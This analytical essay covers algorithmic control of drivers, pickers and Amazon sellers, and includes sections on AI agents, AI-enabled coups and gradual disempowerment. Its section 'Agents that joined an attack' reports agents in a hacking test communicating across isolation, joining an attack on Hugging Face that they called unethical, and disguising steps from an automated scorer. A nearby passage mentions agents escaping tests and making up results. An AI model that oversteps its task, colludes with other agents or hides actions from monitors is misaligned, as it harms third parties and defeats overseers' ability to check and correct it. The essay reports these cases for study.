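Drivers who log in to Uber receive trip offers that lapse after a few seconds. Uber didn't show drivers the destination before they accepted, so it was hard to judge whether a trip would pay. Drivers could decline, but the company recorded how many offers they turned down. Once they accept, their phones show a route. They can choose a different one, but Uber has suspended drivers whom its systems suspected of making detours to raise the fare, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report.

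Uber also sets the fare. When it expects a shortage of drivers in an area, it raises the price there (surge pricing) and notifies nearby drivers, who often found these increases erratic. Uber and Lyft both assigned rides in advance, so a driver could receive her next trip before the current one ended. She could pause this feature, but it restarted when she next logged in and accepted a ride. Passengers rate drivers, and a driver whose average rating or acceptance rate falls too low may lose her account, which platforms call deactivation.

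| Step | What the driver can do | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Refuse, at the cost of a lower acceptance rate | Market offer with a possible penalty |
| Time to accept | Nothing | Command |
| Route | Choose another and risk a suspicion of fraud | Close to a command |
| Price | Take it, or drive to where it is higher | Market, except that one company sets the price |
| Rating | Please the passenger | Supervision by customers |
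| Bonus | Earn it or do without | Incentive |
| Deactivation | Appeal | Punishment |

The job offer is the hardest step to classify. Suppose a driver gets 100 offers a week, and the company pays a €60 bonus to anyone who accepts at least 80 of them. Her first 20 refusals cost her only the fares she turns down, so she can treat those offers as ordinary market offers and decline the bad ones. Her 21st refusal also costs her the €60 bonus. That offer looks the same on her phone as the others, but she will probably take it however bad it is. If the penalty were the loss of her account, the offer would effectively be an order.

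Drivers do seem to feel this pressure. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), by two staff members of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes the group's research across a dozen countries. Drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Uber says it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021, but the figures are hard to compare because Uber's excludes drivers suspected of fraud. Even a few deactivations could influence many drivers, because someone who doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies has to stay well clear of it.

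### A picker's shift

A warehouse picker, who collects goods from the shelves to fill orders, has much less choice than a driver. Amazon stocked its large warehouses by putting each item wherever there was space, so pickers could not work out where anything was. They had to go where the system sent them, and when it broke down they had no way to find the goods. Stocking shelves this way takes away knowledge that would give workers some power over their employer, much as knowing who lived in a province gave local landlords power over emperors who didn't.

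Kellogg and colleagues also describe a large warehouse company where handheld scanners tracked each worker in detail, including lateness and time spent searching bins for missing items. The software combined these measurements into a score. Workers and managers could see all day whether each person was on target, and a consistently low score alerted a manager to step in.

Pickers follow commands at almost every step of this shift, including which item to pick, from which shelf and how fast, with few of the incentives that guide drivers. The software mainly saves managers time. Checking on 100 pickers for five minutes each takes a manager more than eight hours a day. If the manager uses the scores to find the ten slowest and checks only on them, this takes 50 minutes, and the manager could supervise several hundred people.

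Mine owners and plantation managers had close control over workers, like that in a warehouse, long before computers, and an assembly line sets the pace for everyone on it. The scanner differs from the assembly line because it measures each person separately. Control over drivers is more of a break with the past, because the company has a record of each trip without a supervisor there. The company also reaches every driver directly, without layers of managers who distort its instructions.

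### Six methods of control

Kellogg and colleagues build on the economist Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. They find that software gives employers two ways to do each.

| Task | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting what workers can see or do | Food-delivery platforms showed couriers only some of the available shifts and orders |
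| Directing | Recommending a choice the employer prefers | Uber urged drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
| Evaluating | Recording behaviour | Trucking firms tracked drivers' speed, braking and idling time |
| Evaluating | Rating workers | One company combined ratings from managers, colleagues and clients into a single score, and high scorers got better access to projects |
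| Disciplining | Replacing workers | Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who kept bidding without winning work |
| Disciplining | Rewarding workers | Platforms gave rewards immediately, sometimes in the form of a game |

Employers have long done all of these things in some form. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software lets employers record more, respond at once and involve outsiders such as customers, while workers often can't tell how the software reaches its results.

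Customers' ratings replace much of the work of supervisors, at no cost to the company. They resemble the reports of Stasi informants, although the company doesn't have to recruit passengers to provide them. Ratings can also be unfair. Studies have found that customers discriminate in online labour markets, and a passenger doesn't have to justify a low rating as a manager might have to.

Algorithmic management can also backfire when workers don't understand the software. In a telecommunications company, a machine-learning model recommended which customers salespeople should approach, without showing them why. Because the salespeople earned commission and often disagreed with the recommendations, they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of them, but it never got the cooperation it wanted.

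Most of these examples come from studies of one or a few companies. They show what employers can do with software, but not how many do it or how much it changes workers' behaviour.

### How common is it?

The best figures on how many firms use such software come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said that their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure was 40 per cent in Japan.

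These percentages depend on a very broad definition. The survey listed 15 uses, including drawing up work schedules and recording working time, and the tools didn't need to involve AI, so a firm with a digital rota and an electronic time clock could count. The range of uses is more informative, as over three-quarters of American managers reported at least ten of the 15, while most Japanese firms with any such tools had only one type.

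In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms used software to instruct workers and 67 per cent to monitor them, but only 35 per cent to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23 per cent used it to reward good work and 14 per cent to punish poor work. Ride-hailing, where a low score can end a worker's income, is therefore not typical of how firms use these tools. Ordinary employers seem to use them mainly to organise and record work, and usually leave punishment to managers.

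The software does not seem to make managers unnecessary either. The OECD found that 60 per cent of managers needed more analytical skill because of the software, and 32 per cent needed more social skill, such as listening and resolving conflicts.

Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a November 2026 report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, in which more than 40 per cent of platform workers reported invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and tasks designed like games.

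### What does it do to output, injuries and pay?

In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said algorithmic management tools had improved their own decisions, mostly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. But managers' opinions of their own decisions are weak evidence about output. Nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, mentioned by 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly responsible for a wrong decision.

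The parcel company UPS estimated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million a year, which explains why a firm would record so much detail. The estimate doesn't show that recording drivers' every move makes them faster, since a better route could save the same minute without any extra effort.

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez simulated an algorithmic management system with workers in three German manufacturing firms, varying it in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Consulting workers made it possible to keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. The simulation tested consultation rather than monitoring, but it suggests that some of the harm comes from how firms design these systems and is not necessary for higher output.

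The evidence on injuries and pay is more worrying but does not isolate the effect of the software. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a press release, cites a Technical University of Dresden study that found German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. Bonuses and ratings may push riders to hurry. The higher first-year figure suggests that inexperience also matters. The two causes could be linked, because a platform that can replace riders quickly has less reason to keep them, so more of its riders will be new.

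Workers elsewhere told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Paying by the trip also removes much of the need for supervision, because the platform loses nothing while a courier waits, whereas an employer who pays by the hour has to make sure that workers don't stand idle. Part of the control that seems to come from software therefore comes from piecework, which is much older.

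To separate these effects, researchers could compare warehouses that introduced individual scores at different times, and record injuries, resignations and wages as well as output. If output rose because the firm paid more for a faster pace, the scores may only have helped it check that workers kept that pace.

### Effort without commitment

Some platforms appear to have a lot of intensive power in Mann's sense. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026 and cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses.

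However, poverty explains much of this. At €4 an hour, 63 hours a week comes to about €1,100 a month. Someone who needs that much to live on, and can't find better work, would work those hours for any company that paid the same rate. The platform benefits from the courier's poverty and helps cause it by setting low rates. It didn't need tracking or ratings to get the 63 hours, but these can affect what couriers do during that time, such as which orders they accept and how fast they ride.

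Workers who have no loyalty to a firm may use its own system against it. Some drivers have agreed to log off together so that the software registers a shortage and raises the fare, then logged back in to collect it. Using prices to move drivers around means the company doesn't have to give them direct orders, but it also lets anyone who can create an apparent shortage raise the price.

Kellogg and colleagues distinguish between employers appealing to workers' self-interest and employers trying to win their "hearts and minds". They treat control by algorithm mainly as an appeal to self-interest. This fits the evidence about drivers and pickers, who respond to scores because their income depends on them. They might behave differently as soon as the scores stopped.

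The software works differently where people are already committed. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors by text message. Its software found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to signal that someone needed emergency help, and moved messages containing it up the queue. Volunteers then answered the people at highest risk in 39 seconds instead of 120. The software made good use of the commitment the volunteers already had.

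### Is measured effort enough?

A company might reply that it doesn't need its workers' commitment. Uber wants passengers to reach their destinations safely and without complaint. The phone records the trip and the passenger reports on the rest, so it makes no difference to the company whether the driver believes in Uber. If drivers leave, others can sign up within days. On this view, employers only ever needed loyalty as a substitute for information about work they couldn't observe.

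The argument for deep control is fairly strong for work that the software records almost completely. But scores also change how people work. Suppose a picker handles one item every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, and spends four of those seconds checking for damage. If the score counts only items, she can skip the check and reach 112 an hour. Her score rises by 12 per cent, but more broken goods reach customers. The company can start counting complaints too, and then add other measures if workers neglect something else.

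Control is harder when nobody notices what workers leave undone. No one complains when a picker doesn't mention a dangerous shelf or a driver doesn't help a new colleague. Treating workers unfairly may also do harm that firms don't see. Kellogg and colleagues cite the sociologist Daniel Beunza, who suggests that workers who think an algorithm is unfair may become more willing to act unethically.

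Employers seem to know that measured effort isn't always enough. While Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who couldn't win work, a consulting firm used software to predict which of its employees were likely to leave. It would have had little reason to do this if it could have replaced them as easily as Uber replaces a driver. Such an employer can try to keep its staff, pay to measure more of what they do, or hand the work to an AI agent. So the reply holds for some jobs, and in those jobs firms do obtain closely controlled effort across great distances, but not the willingness to do more than the software can check. Mann's examples of intensive power, such as a general strike, depend heavily on that willingness.

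### Courts and regulators

Workers under algorithmic management still resist, and some have won in court. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. That year Spain's Supreme Court ruled that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

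The largest penalty began with complaints from 171 French Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators. EU law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious consequences for people since 2018. The Dutch authority found that some permanent deactivations were also automatic, which Uber denies. Uber has appealed. It says that it ended the practices years ago and now has people review such cases, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

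### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through a platform are employees if the facts point to "direction and control", unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a guide for businesses, explains that how people work, including any automated monitoring, counts for more than the wording of the contract. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

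Under the directive, only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people, and consult workers' representatives before changing them. They may not monitor private conversations, track off-duty workers, process data about workers' emotional state, or predict whether workers will join a union. They must also provide a private channel for workers to organise, which would make it easier for couriers to plan a strike or a joint log-off.

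Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

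Even some states that met the deadline acted weakly. Lithuania's parliament passed its law by 93 votes to 3, but tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams* reports that fines will start only in 2028. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that Estonia, after lobbying by the platforms Bolt and Wolt, chose the minimum the directive allows. Still, Estonian platforms must now tell workers whether refusing orders or getting low ratings reduces the work they receive, and must respond within 14 days to requests to review an automated decision.

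The law's rule on refusals makes the platform's power more authoritative and less diffused, though it doesn't weaken the penalty itself. A courier who doesn't know why she is getting fewer orders may blame a slow evening. If she knows that refusals reduce her orders, she faces something much closer to a command, which she can resent, challenge in court or discuss with other couriers.

The presumption of employment may push platforms the other way. A company that wants its drivers to remain self-employed has a reason to replace explicit instructions with prices and bonuses, which look less like direction. A judge would then have to decide whether a payment like the €60 bonus is a reward a driver is free to ignore or a rule about how many offers she must accept.

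Human review requires few extra staff. Suppose a platform with a million drivers flags 3 per cent of them each month and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each case. The 30,000 cases take 10,000 hours, or full-time work for about 60 people, one for every 16,000 drivers. If each case took two hours, the platform would need 375 people, still one for every 2,700 drivers. Human review therefore doesn't restore the old limit on how many workers a firm can control. It protects drivers only if reviewers are able and willing to overrule the software. In the OECD survey, 27 per cent of managers who used such tools reported that people couldn't follow the software's logic.

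### Warehouse quotas in the United States

Some American states regulate the pace of work directly. California's law on warehouse quotas, in force since 2022, requires large employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet. It also forbids quotas that would prevent them from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. New York and several other states have passed similar laws.

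These laws still let employers measure every movement and set a demanding pace within those limits. Their main effect is probably to help workers prove that a quota is unlawful, because a worker who knows her target and her own speed can show that she had no time for a break. A driver who skips a break to keep her bonus has no comparable protection, since nobody set her a quota.

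## Can AI agents replace the people whose commitment was needed?

Employers who can't measure how well a job is done have to rely on the goodwill of whoever does it, unless they can give the job to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent's owner doesn't have to pay it wages or win its loyalty, and can start more copies if there is enough computing power. If agents could do enough kinds of work, a ruler or employer could get the effort that used to require intensive power without persuading or coercing anyone.

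Rulers have always needed the cooperation of some people, such as soldiers and clerks, to control the rest. AI agents could make that cooperation unnecessary, although control over agents would not itself be intensive power in Mann's sense, because that is power over people.

### People who can say no

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need for people's commitment has protected ordinary people more than they realise. Citizens influence a government by voting, but also because it needs their labour, taxes and military service. States that wanted educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

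States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when this dependence is weak. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most tax revenue came from AI. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states and save money, and because AI systems, if properly controlled, don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. Sharing out the proceeds would not restore the balance, since citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

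Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written about AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, she points out that launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon takes many willing helpers, which limits how outrageous the project can be. With enough AI agents, a small group could do without their consent. A head of state might give the military AI systems loyal to him personally, and then cancel elections.

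Hadshar also thinks that AI would make it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who hires people has to find those with the right skills, persuade them to do the job and fit them into an organisation that becomes inefficient beyond a certain size. Running more copies of an AI system only takes more computing power.

The two arguments differ about who ends up in control. After a successful coup, a small group gives the orders. In gradual disempowerment, perhaps nobody is in control, because AI systems work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. So only the coup argument supports the claim that AI gives a ruler both reach and depth.

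### What the arguments assume

The arguments about coups and gradual disempowerment both depend on AI that can do most of the work people do now, including the work of people who could refuse to cooperate. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI never improved further, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. A coup also requires agents that obey the plotters rather than the law, their developer's rules or some aim of their own. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require this, because citizens could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

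Kulveit and colleagues also have to assume that governments treat citizens well largely because they need them. The oil states offer some support for this, but democracies let retired people vote even though they do little paid work and don't serve in armies. Qureshi doubted that citizens would accept losing rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar replied that she doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines elections continuing while a few people control the choice of candidates and decide foreign policy and investment. Citizens would still have a legal way to remove this group, but they might not notice that they needed to.

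*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts in which AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is one of the two scenarios it examines. Whether progress would continue matters because people keep their leverage until agents have actually replaced them. Workers who see this coming can strike while a strike would still be effective. Hadshar agrees that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, but thinks they might fail to prevent it because events moved too fast, other crises distracted them, or AI had made some of the current elite rich.

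### One engineer and about 50 workflows

The best-documented example of one person directing many agents is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Until this year, Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents some common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that this would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

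In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another round of work corrected what they found. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to the translation, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. But about two minutes into the first full run, agents were interfering with one another's unfinished work, and he had to change their instructions. At one stage, 64 of them were working at once. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems and correcting the workflows that produced it.

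Sumner could not have checked the code himself. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and someone who read 500 lines an hour would need more than 130 working days to read the equivalent of the original program. He relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which worked on the new version because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. They make about a million checks on how the program behaves, a more detailed definition of success than most jobs have.

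The account is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found good evidence that it contained the new version of Bun. This supports the claim that the code works well enough to ship, but doesn't show how much supervision the work took.

### An agent workforce

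Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic has also published on its own use of agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

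Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including staff messages, and it sells the model they describe. It may be able to offer better evidence soon, since Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees.

The number of AI agents running doesn't show how much useful work they do, and someone still has to check that work. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000. Each person would have to direct as much work as 1,000 people do now. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 29 seconds to check what each of those 1,000 would have done. The news site The Decoder reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so such a company would have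 to let machines do almost all the checking too.

### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

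Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the attack grew out of their joint efforts to get a passing score anyway. In their reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task but still joined it, saying that the research would be useful to the group and that they wanted to help other agents.

The attack spread much as a general strike does, which is Mann's example of power that is both intensive and diffused. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. As in most strikes, there was also some central direction, with one agent handing out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. Whatever explains this behaviour, OpenAI's workforce of agents was highly mobilised for something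 nobody at the company had asked it to do.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their report, though they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A hacking test with impossible tasks is also very different from ordinary office work. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies did something their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. It is hard to say how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly.

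A company can replace disobedient agents more easily than a government can replace a mutinous army. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack. OpenAI also claims that its newer GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved.

### More subordinates, less obedience?

In the control-loss model, a hierarchy with 1,000 people at the bottom needs 111 superiors if each directs ten people. If 90 per cent of an instruction survives each of the three steps down, 73 per cent of it reaches the bottom. One person directing 1,000 agents would do as well if the agents carried out 73 per cent of their instructions, and the other 110 superiors would not be needed. Agents can therefore be considerably less faithful than human subordinates and still be worth using.

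However, the model only counts work that is left undone. An agent that exceeds its instructions can do more damage than one that does no work. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents does work worth €100, and one of them causes €50,000 of damage. The damage cancels half the value of all their work. If doubling the number of agents also doubles the number of such accidents, the damage still cancels half the value.

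Human subordinates make different mistakes from one another, and some will object to an order that seems wrong. Copies of the same model are more likely to go wrong in the same way at the same time, so one fault can affect the whole workforce, although it is also easier to study once someone has found it. A coup plotter would like subordinates who never refuse, but they would also carry out his badly worded orders.

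A second AI system can check what the agents do. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action its agents try to take before they carry it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000, some of which were probably harmless. If the monitor had missed one dangerous action for every hundred it blocked, over 200 would have gone ahead. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and only about 50 cases reach a person.

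The people at the top therefore depend on what machines include in their reports, much as Mielke depended on his officers. The records may also be inaccurate. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated contained steps that agents had successfully disguised, though only on a small scale. The agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI, but anyone who read the records could have been misled.

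Agents clearly raise the span of control, at least in software. How much fidelity they lose seems to depend mainly on whether someone can test the result. Sumner's tests caught many errors that he would never have found by reading. A government that asked agents to keep a province loyal would have no such test, and might not learn that they had misunderstood until the province revolted.

### Who would still have to cooperate?

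A ruler with perfectly obedient agents would still depend on people. The agents described here work through computers, so people have to repair power stations, drive lorries and make most arrests. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay that also warns that citizens could lose their leverage, accepts that autonomous armed forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Agents also need chips and electricity, much as ancient armies needed grain, and whoever supplies the chips and electricity can stop them.

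Legal authority also depends on people who recognise it. An agent can draft an order to freeze a bank account, but the bank obeys because a judge has signed it. Someone who seized power with a million agents would still need banks, courts and foreign governments to accept his decisions, or enough force to compel them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work of drafting and interpreting laws, but that alone wouldn't make anyone accept a usurper's right to rule.

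This is a strong objection to the idea that a small group could soon rule without anyone's help, but a weaker one to the claim that rulers will need fewer people. A ruler who needs 10,000 loyal people instead of 500,000 can choose them more carefully, pay them better and watch them more closely. But each of them may be harder to replace. If a few hundred technicians keep the data centres running, they could do more damage by stopping work than thousands of clerks could today. A small group of specialists would then hold the power to refuse, and other citizens would benefit only if the specialists used it on their behalf.

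Something like this may already be happening in AI companies. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary writes that his departure added to public anxiety about AI, and within days several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. The executives may have had other reasons, but a delivery courier who resigned over the same fear would probably have attracted no attention.

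## How does a platform marketplace turn exchange into private rule?

Market exchange is Mann's example of power that reaches many people without commanding them, but some markets now have an owner. Amazon sells goods itself and also runs a marketplace where other businesses sell under its rules. These sellers buy their own stock, set their own prices and bear the loss if it doesn't sell. In the second quarter of 2023, they accounted for about 60 per cent of the units sold on Amazon.

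Market owners exercise private rule if they can make binding decisions about trade between other people and enforce those decisions themselves. Much of the public evidence on how far Amazon does this comes from the *Complaint* (2023), in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states accuse the company of illegally protecting a monopoly. The FTC quotes internal Amazon documents, but it chose them to win a case, and no trial has yet tested its claims.

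### A kettle seller on Amazon

Anyone who wants to sell on Amazon must first accept its Business Solutions Agreement. Sellers join voluntarily, but the terms then bind them, and Amazon can change those terms. In September 2018 it added stricter duties for businesses that own or represent a brand, and the FTC says Amazon can put a seller in this group even if the seller objects. These sellers must offer most of their range on Amazon, keep nearly all of it in stock and use Amazon's delivery service for the vast majority of it. At least 95 per cent of the time, their prices in other online shops must be no lower than on Amazon. These duties are commands in Mann's sense, because sellers know what Amazon requires and that it may expel them if they don't comply.

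When shoppers search for a kettle, Amazon's software ranks the results, and a seller near the bottom sells little, although nobody has told her to do anything. She can pay for an advertisement to appear higher up. The FTC alleges that Amazon crowded its results with advertisements, including irrelevant ones that its staff called "defects", so that most sellers now have to advertise to reach shoppers. If ten kettle sellers all buy advertisements, each pays, but they may end up in much the same order as if none had.

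When several sellers offer the same kettle, they share one product page. An algorithm picks one of their offers, and the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons apply only to that offer. Sellers call this default offer the Buy Box. The Arizona Attorney General (2024) has sued Amazon, alleging that the algorithm is biased and that the page obscures the other offers. Here too, no one instructs the seller, but she has a strong reason to find out what the algorithm rewards.

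The FTC says Amazon's fees reportedly take almost half of a typical seller's sales revenue if she uses its delivery service. Buyers pay Amazon, which deducts its fees before paying the seller, so she can't withhold them, just as an employee can't withhold income tax that the employer deducts. She could deliver her goods herself, but the FTC alleges that she would then lose access to Prime, Amazon's subscription service, and to many of its members. Amazon once relaxed this condition. According to the FTC, an executive had an "oh crap" moment when he realised that sellers would run their own warehouses and use them to supply other marketplaces, and Amazon later restored the condition.

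Amazon can also suspend a seller or close her account. It carries out a suspension itself, so it doesn't need her to obey. She can appeal, but the appeal goes first to Amazon, which wrote the rule and decided she had broken it. An EU regulation adopted in 2019 required marketplaces to give reasons for a suspension and to run a complaints procedure. This helps a seller who has made no mistake, though she may run out of money before she gets an answer.

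### How much is the default offer worth?

Suppose five sellers offer the same kettle on a shared page, where shoppers buy 1,000 a month. If the default offer takes 80 per cent of sales, the seller who has it sells 800 kettles, and the other four sell 50 each if they split the rest equally. At a profit of $10 a kettle, a seller would earn $8,000 a month with the default offer and $500 without it. She would earn more by cutting her price by as much as $9.37 than by losing the default offer.

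The default offer seems to matter even more. The FTC says this offer accounts for nearly 98 per cent of Amazon's sales, and Arizona's lawyers give the same figure.

| Share of sales through the default offer | Sales with it | Sales without it | Largest price cut worth making to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 50 | $9.37 |
| 98% | 980 | 5 | $9.94 |

These figures don't show exactly how much a particular seller would lose. The 98 per cent is an average for the whole site, including products with only one seller, and some customers may look for a seller they know. But the FTC quotes Amazon as recognising that sales "tank" when a seller loses the default offer.

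Part of this pressure is ordinary competition. Five people selling identical kettles in a street market would also undercut one another until they made almost nothing. Amazon's own power is easier to see when it withholds the default offer from all five. The FTC alleges that if Amazon's software disqualifies every offer for a product, the buttons disappear from the page. Amazon may also show the product lower in search results, hide its price there and exclude it from some advertisements and recommendations. These measures can make the cheapest kettle on Amazon very hard to find, which competition between the five sellers would not do.

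### From a clause to an algorithm

From at least 2011 to March 2019, Amazon's contract with American sellers forbade them to charge less on other websites. Amazon dropped this clause in Europe in August 2013, after competition authorities began to investigate, and in the United States three months after a senator asked regulators to look into it.

The FTC alleges that Amazon kept enforcing the same rule with software, and that staff wrote a few weeks later that Amazon's expectations and policies had not changed. An algorithm takes the default offer away from a seller if it finds the same product even a penny cheaper at another shop on Amazon's list, which Amazon made much longer after it dropped the clause. Amazon tells the seller the lower price but not where it found it. According to the FTC, a seller who doesn't know which discount lost her the sale will avoid discounting anywhere.

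This could raise prices in shops that Amazon doesn't own. Suppose the kettle seller needs $24 from each kettle after fees. If Amazon's fees are half the price, she has to charge $48 on Amazon. On her own website, where delivery and payment cost her 20 per cent, she could charge $30. But if she does, she loses the default offer on Amazon, and if she also charges $30 on Amazon, she gets only $15 for each kettle sold there. She will probably charge $48 in both places. Someone who buys from her website and has never used Amazon then pays $18 more than she needed to charge.

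German regulators worried that a similar comparison of prices could have the opposite effect, forcing sellers to cut their prices until they couldn't cover their costs. *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes three checks that Amazon carried out on sellers in Germany. Amazon removed offers far above a price cap that it had calculated. It took the default offer away from sellers whose prices were more modestly above the cap, and from those whose price, with delivery, was above the lowest at an outside competitor.

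The two concerns are compatible, because the seller's response depends on who controls the lower price. She can raise a lower price on her own website, but if a rival retailer sells the kettle for less, she has to cut her price on Amazon. The FTC notes that brand owners, whom Amazon kept under a contractual price rule, have more influence over prices elsewhere than resellers do.

The clause was an order that a seller could read and show to a lawyer or a senator. The algorithm works mainly through lost sales, so sellers respond for commercial reasons to a decision made by an identifiable company. Those are two of the conditions for commanding the circumstances in which people trade. The case isn't pure, though, because if a seller is notified that her kettle is cheaper elsewhere and that she has lost the default offer, that comes close to an order to change one of the prices.

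### What have courts and regulators decided?

Only some of the claims against Amazon have led to a finding.

| Authority | Conduct | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and 17 states | Penalising sellers for lower prices elsewhere and tying Prime to Amazon's delivery service | Allegation, with a trial due in late March 2027 |
| California | Price agreements that kept prices up in other shops | Allegation, with the January 2027 trial date in doubt |
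| Arizona | A biased choice of default offer | Allegation, made in May 2024 |
| Germany | Hiding or removing offers because of their price | Finding, which a federal court will review on 26 January 2027 |
| Italy | Reserving Prime's advantages for users of Amazon's delivery service | Finding in 2021, with a fine |

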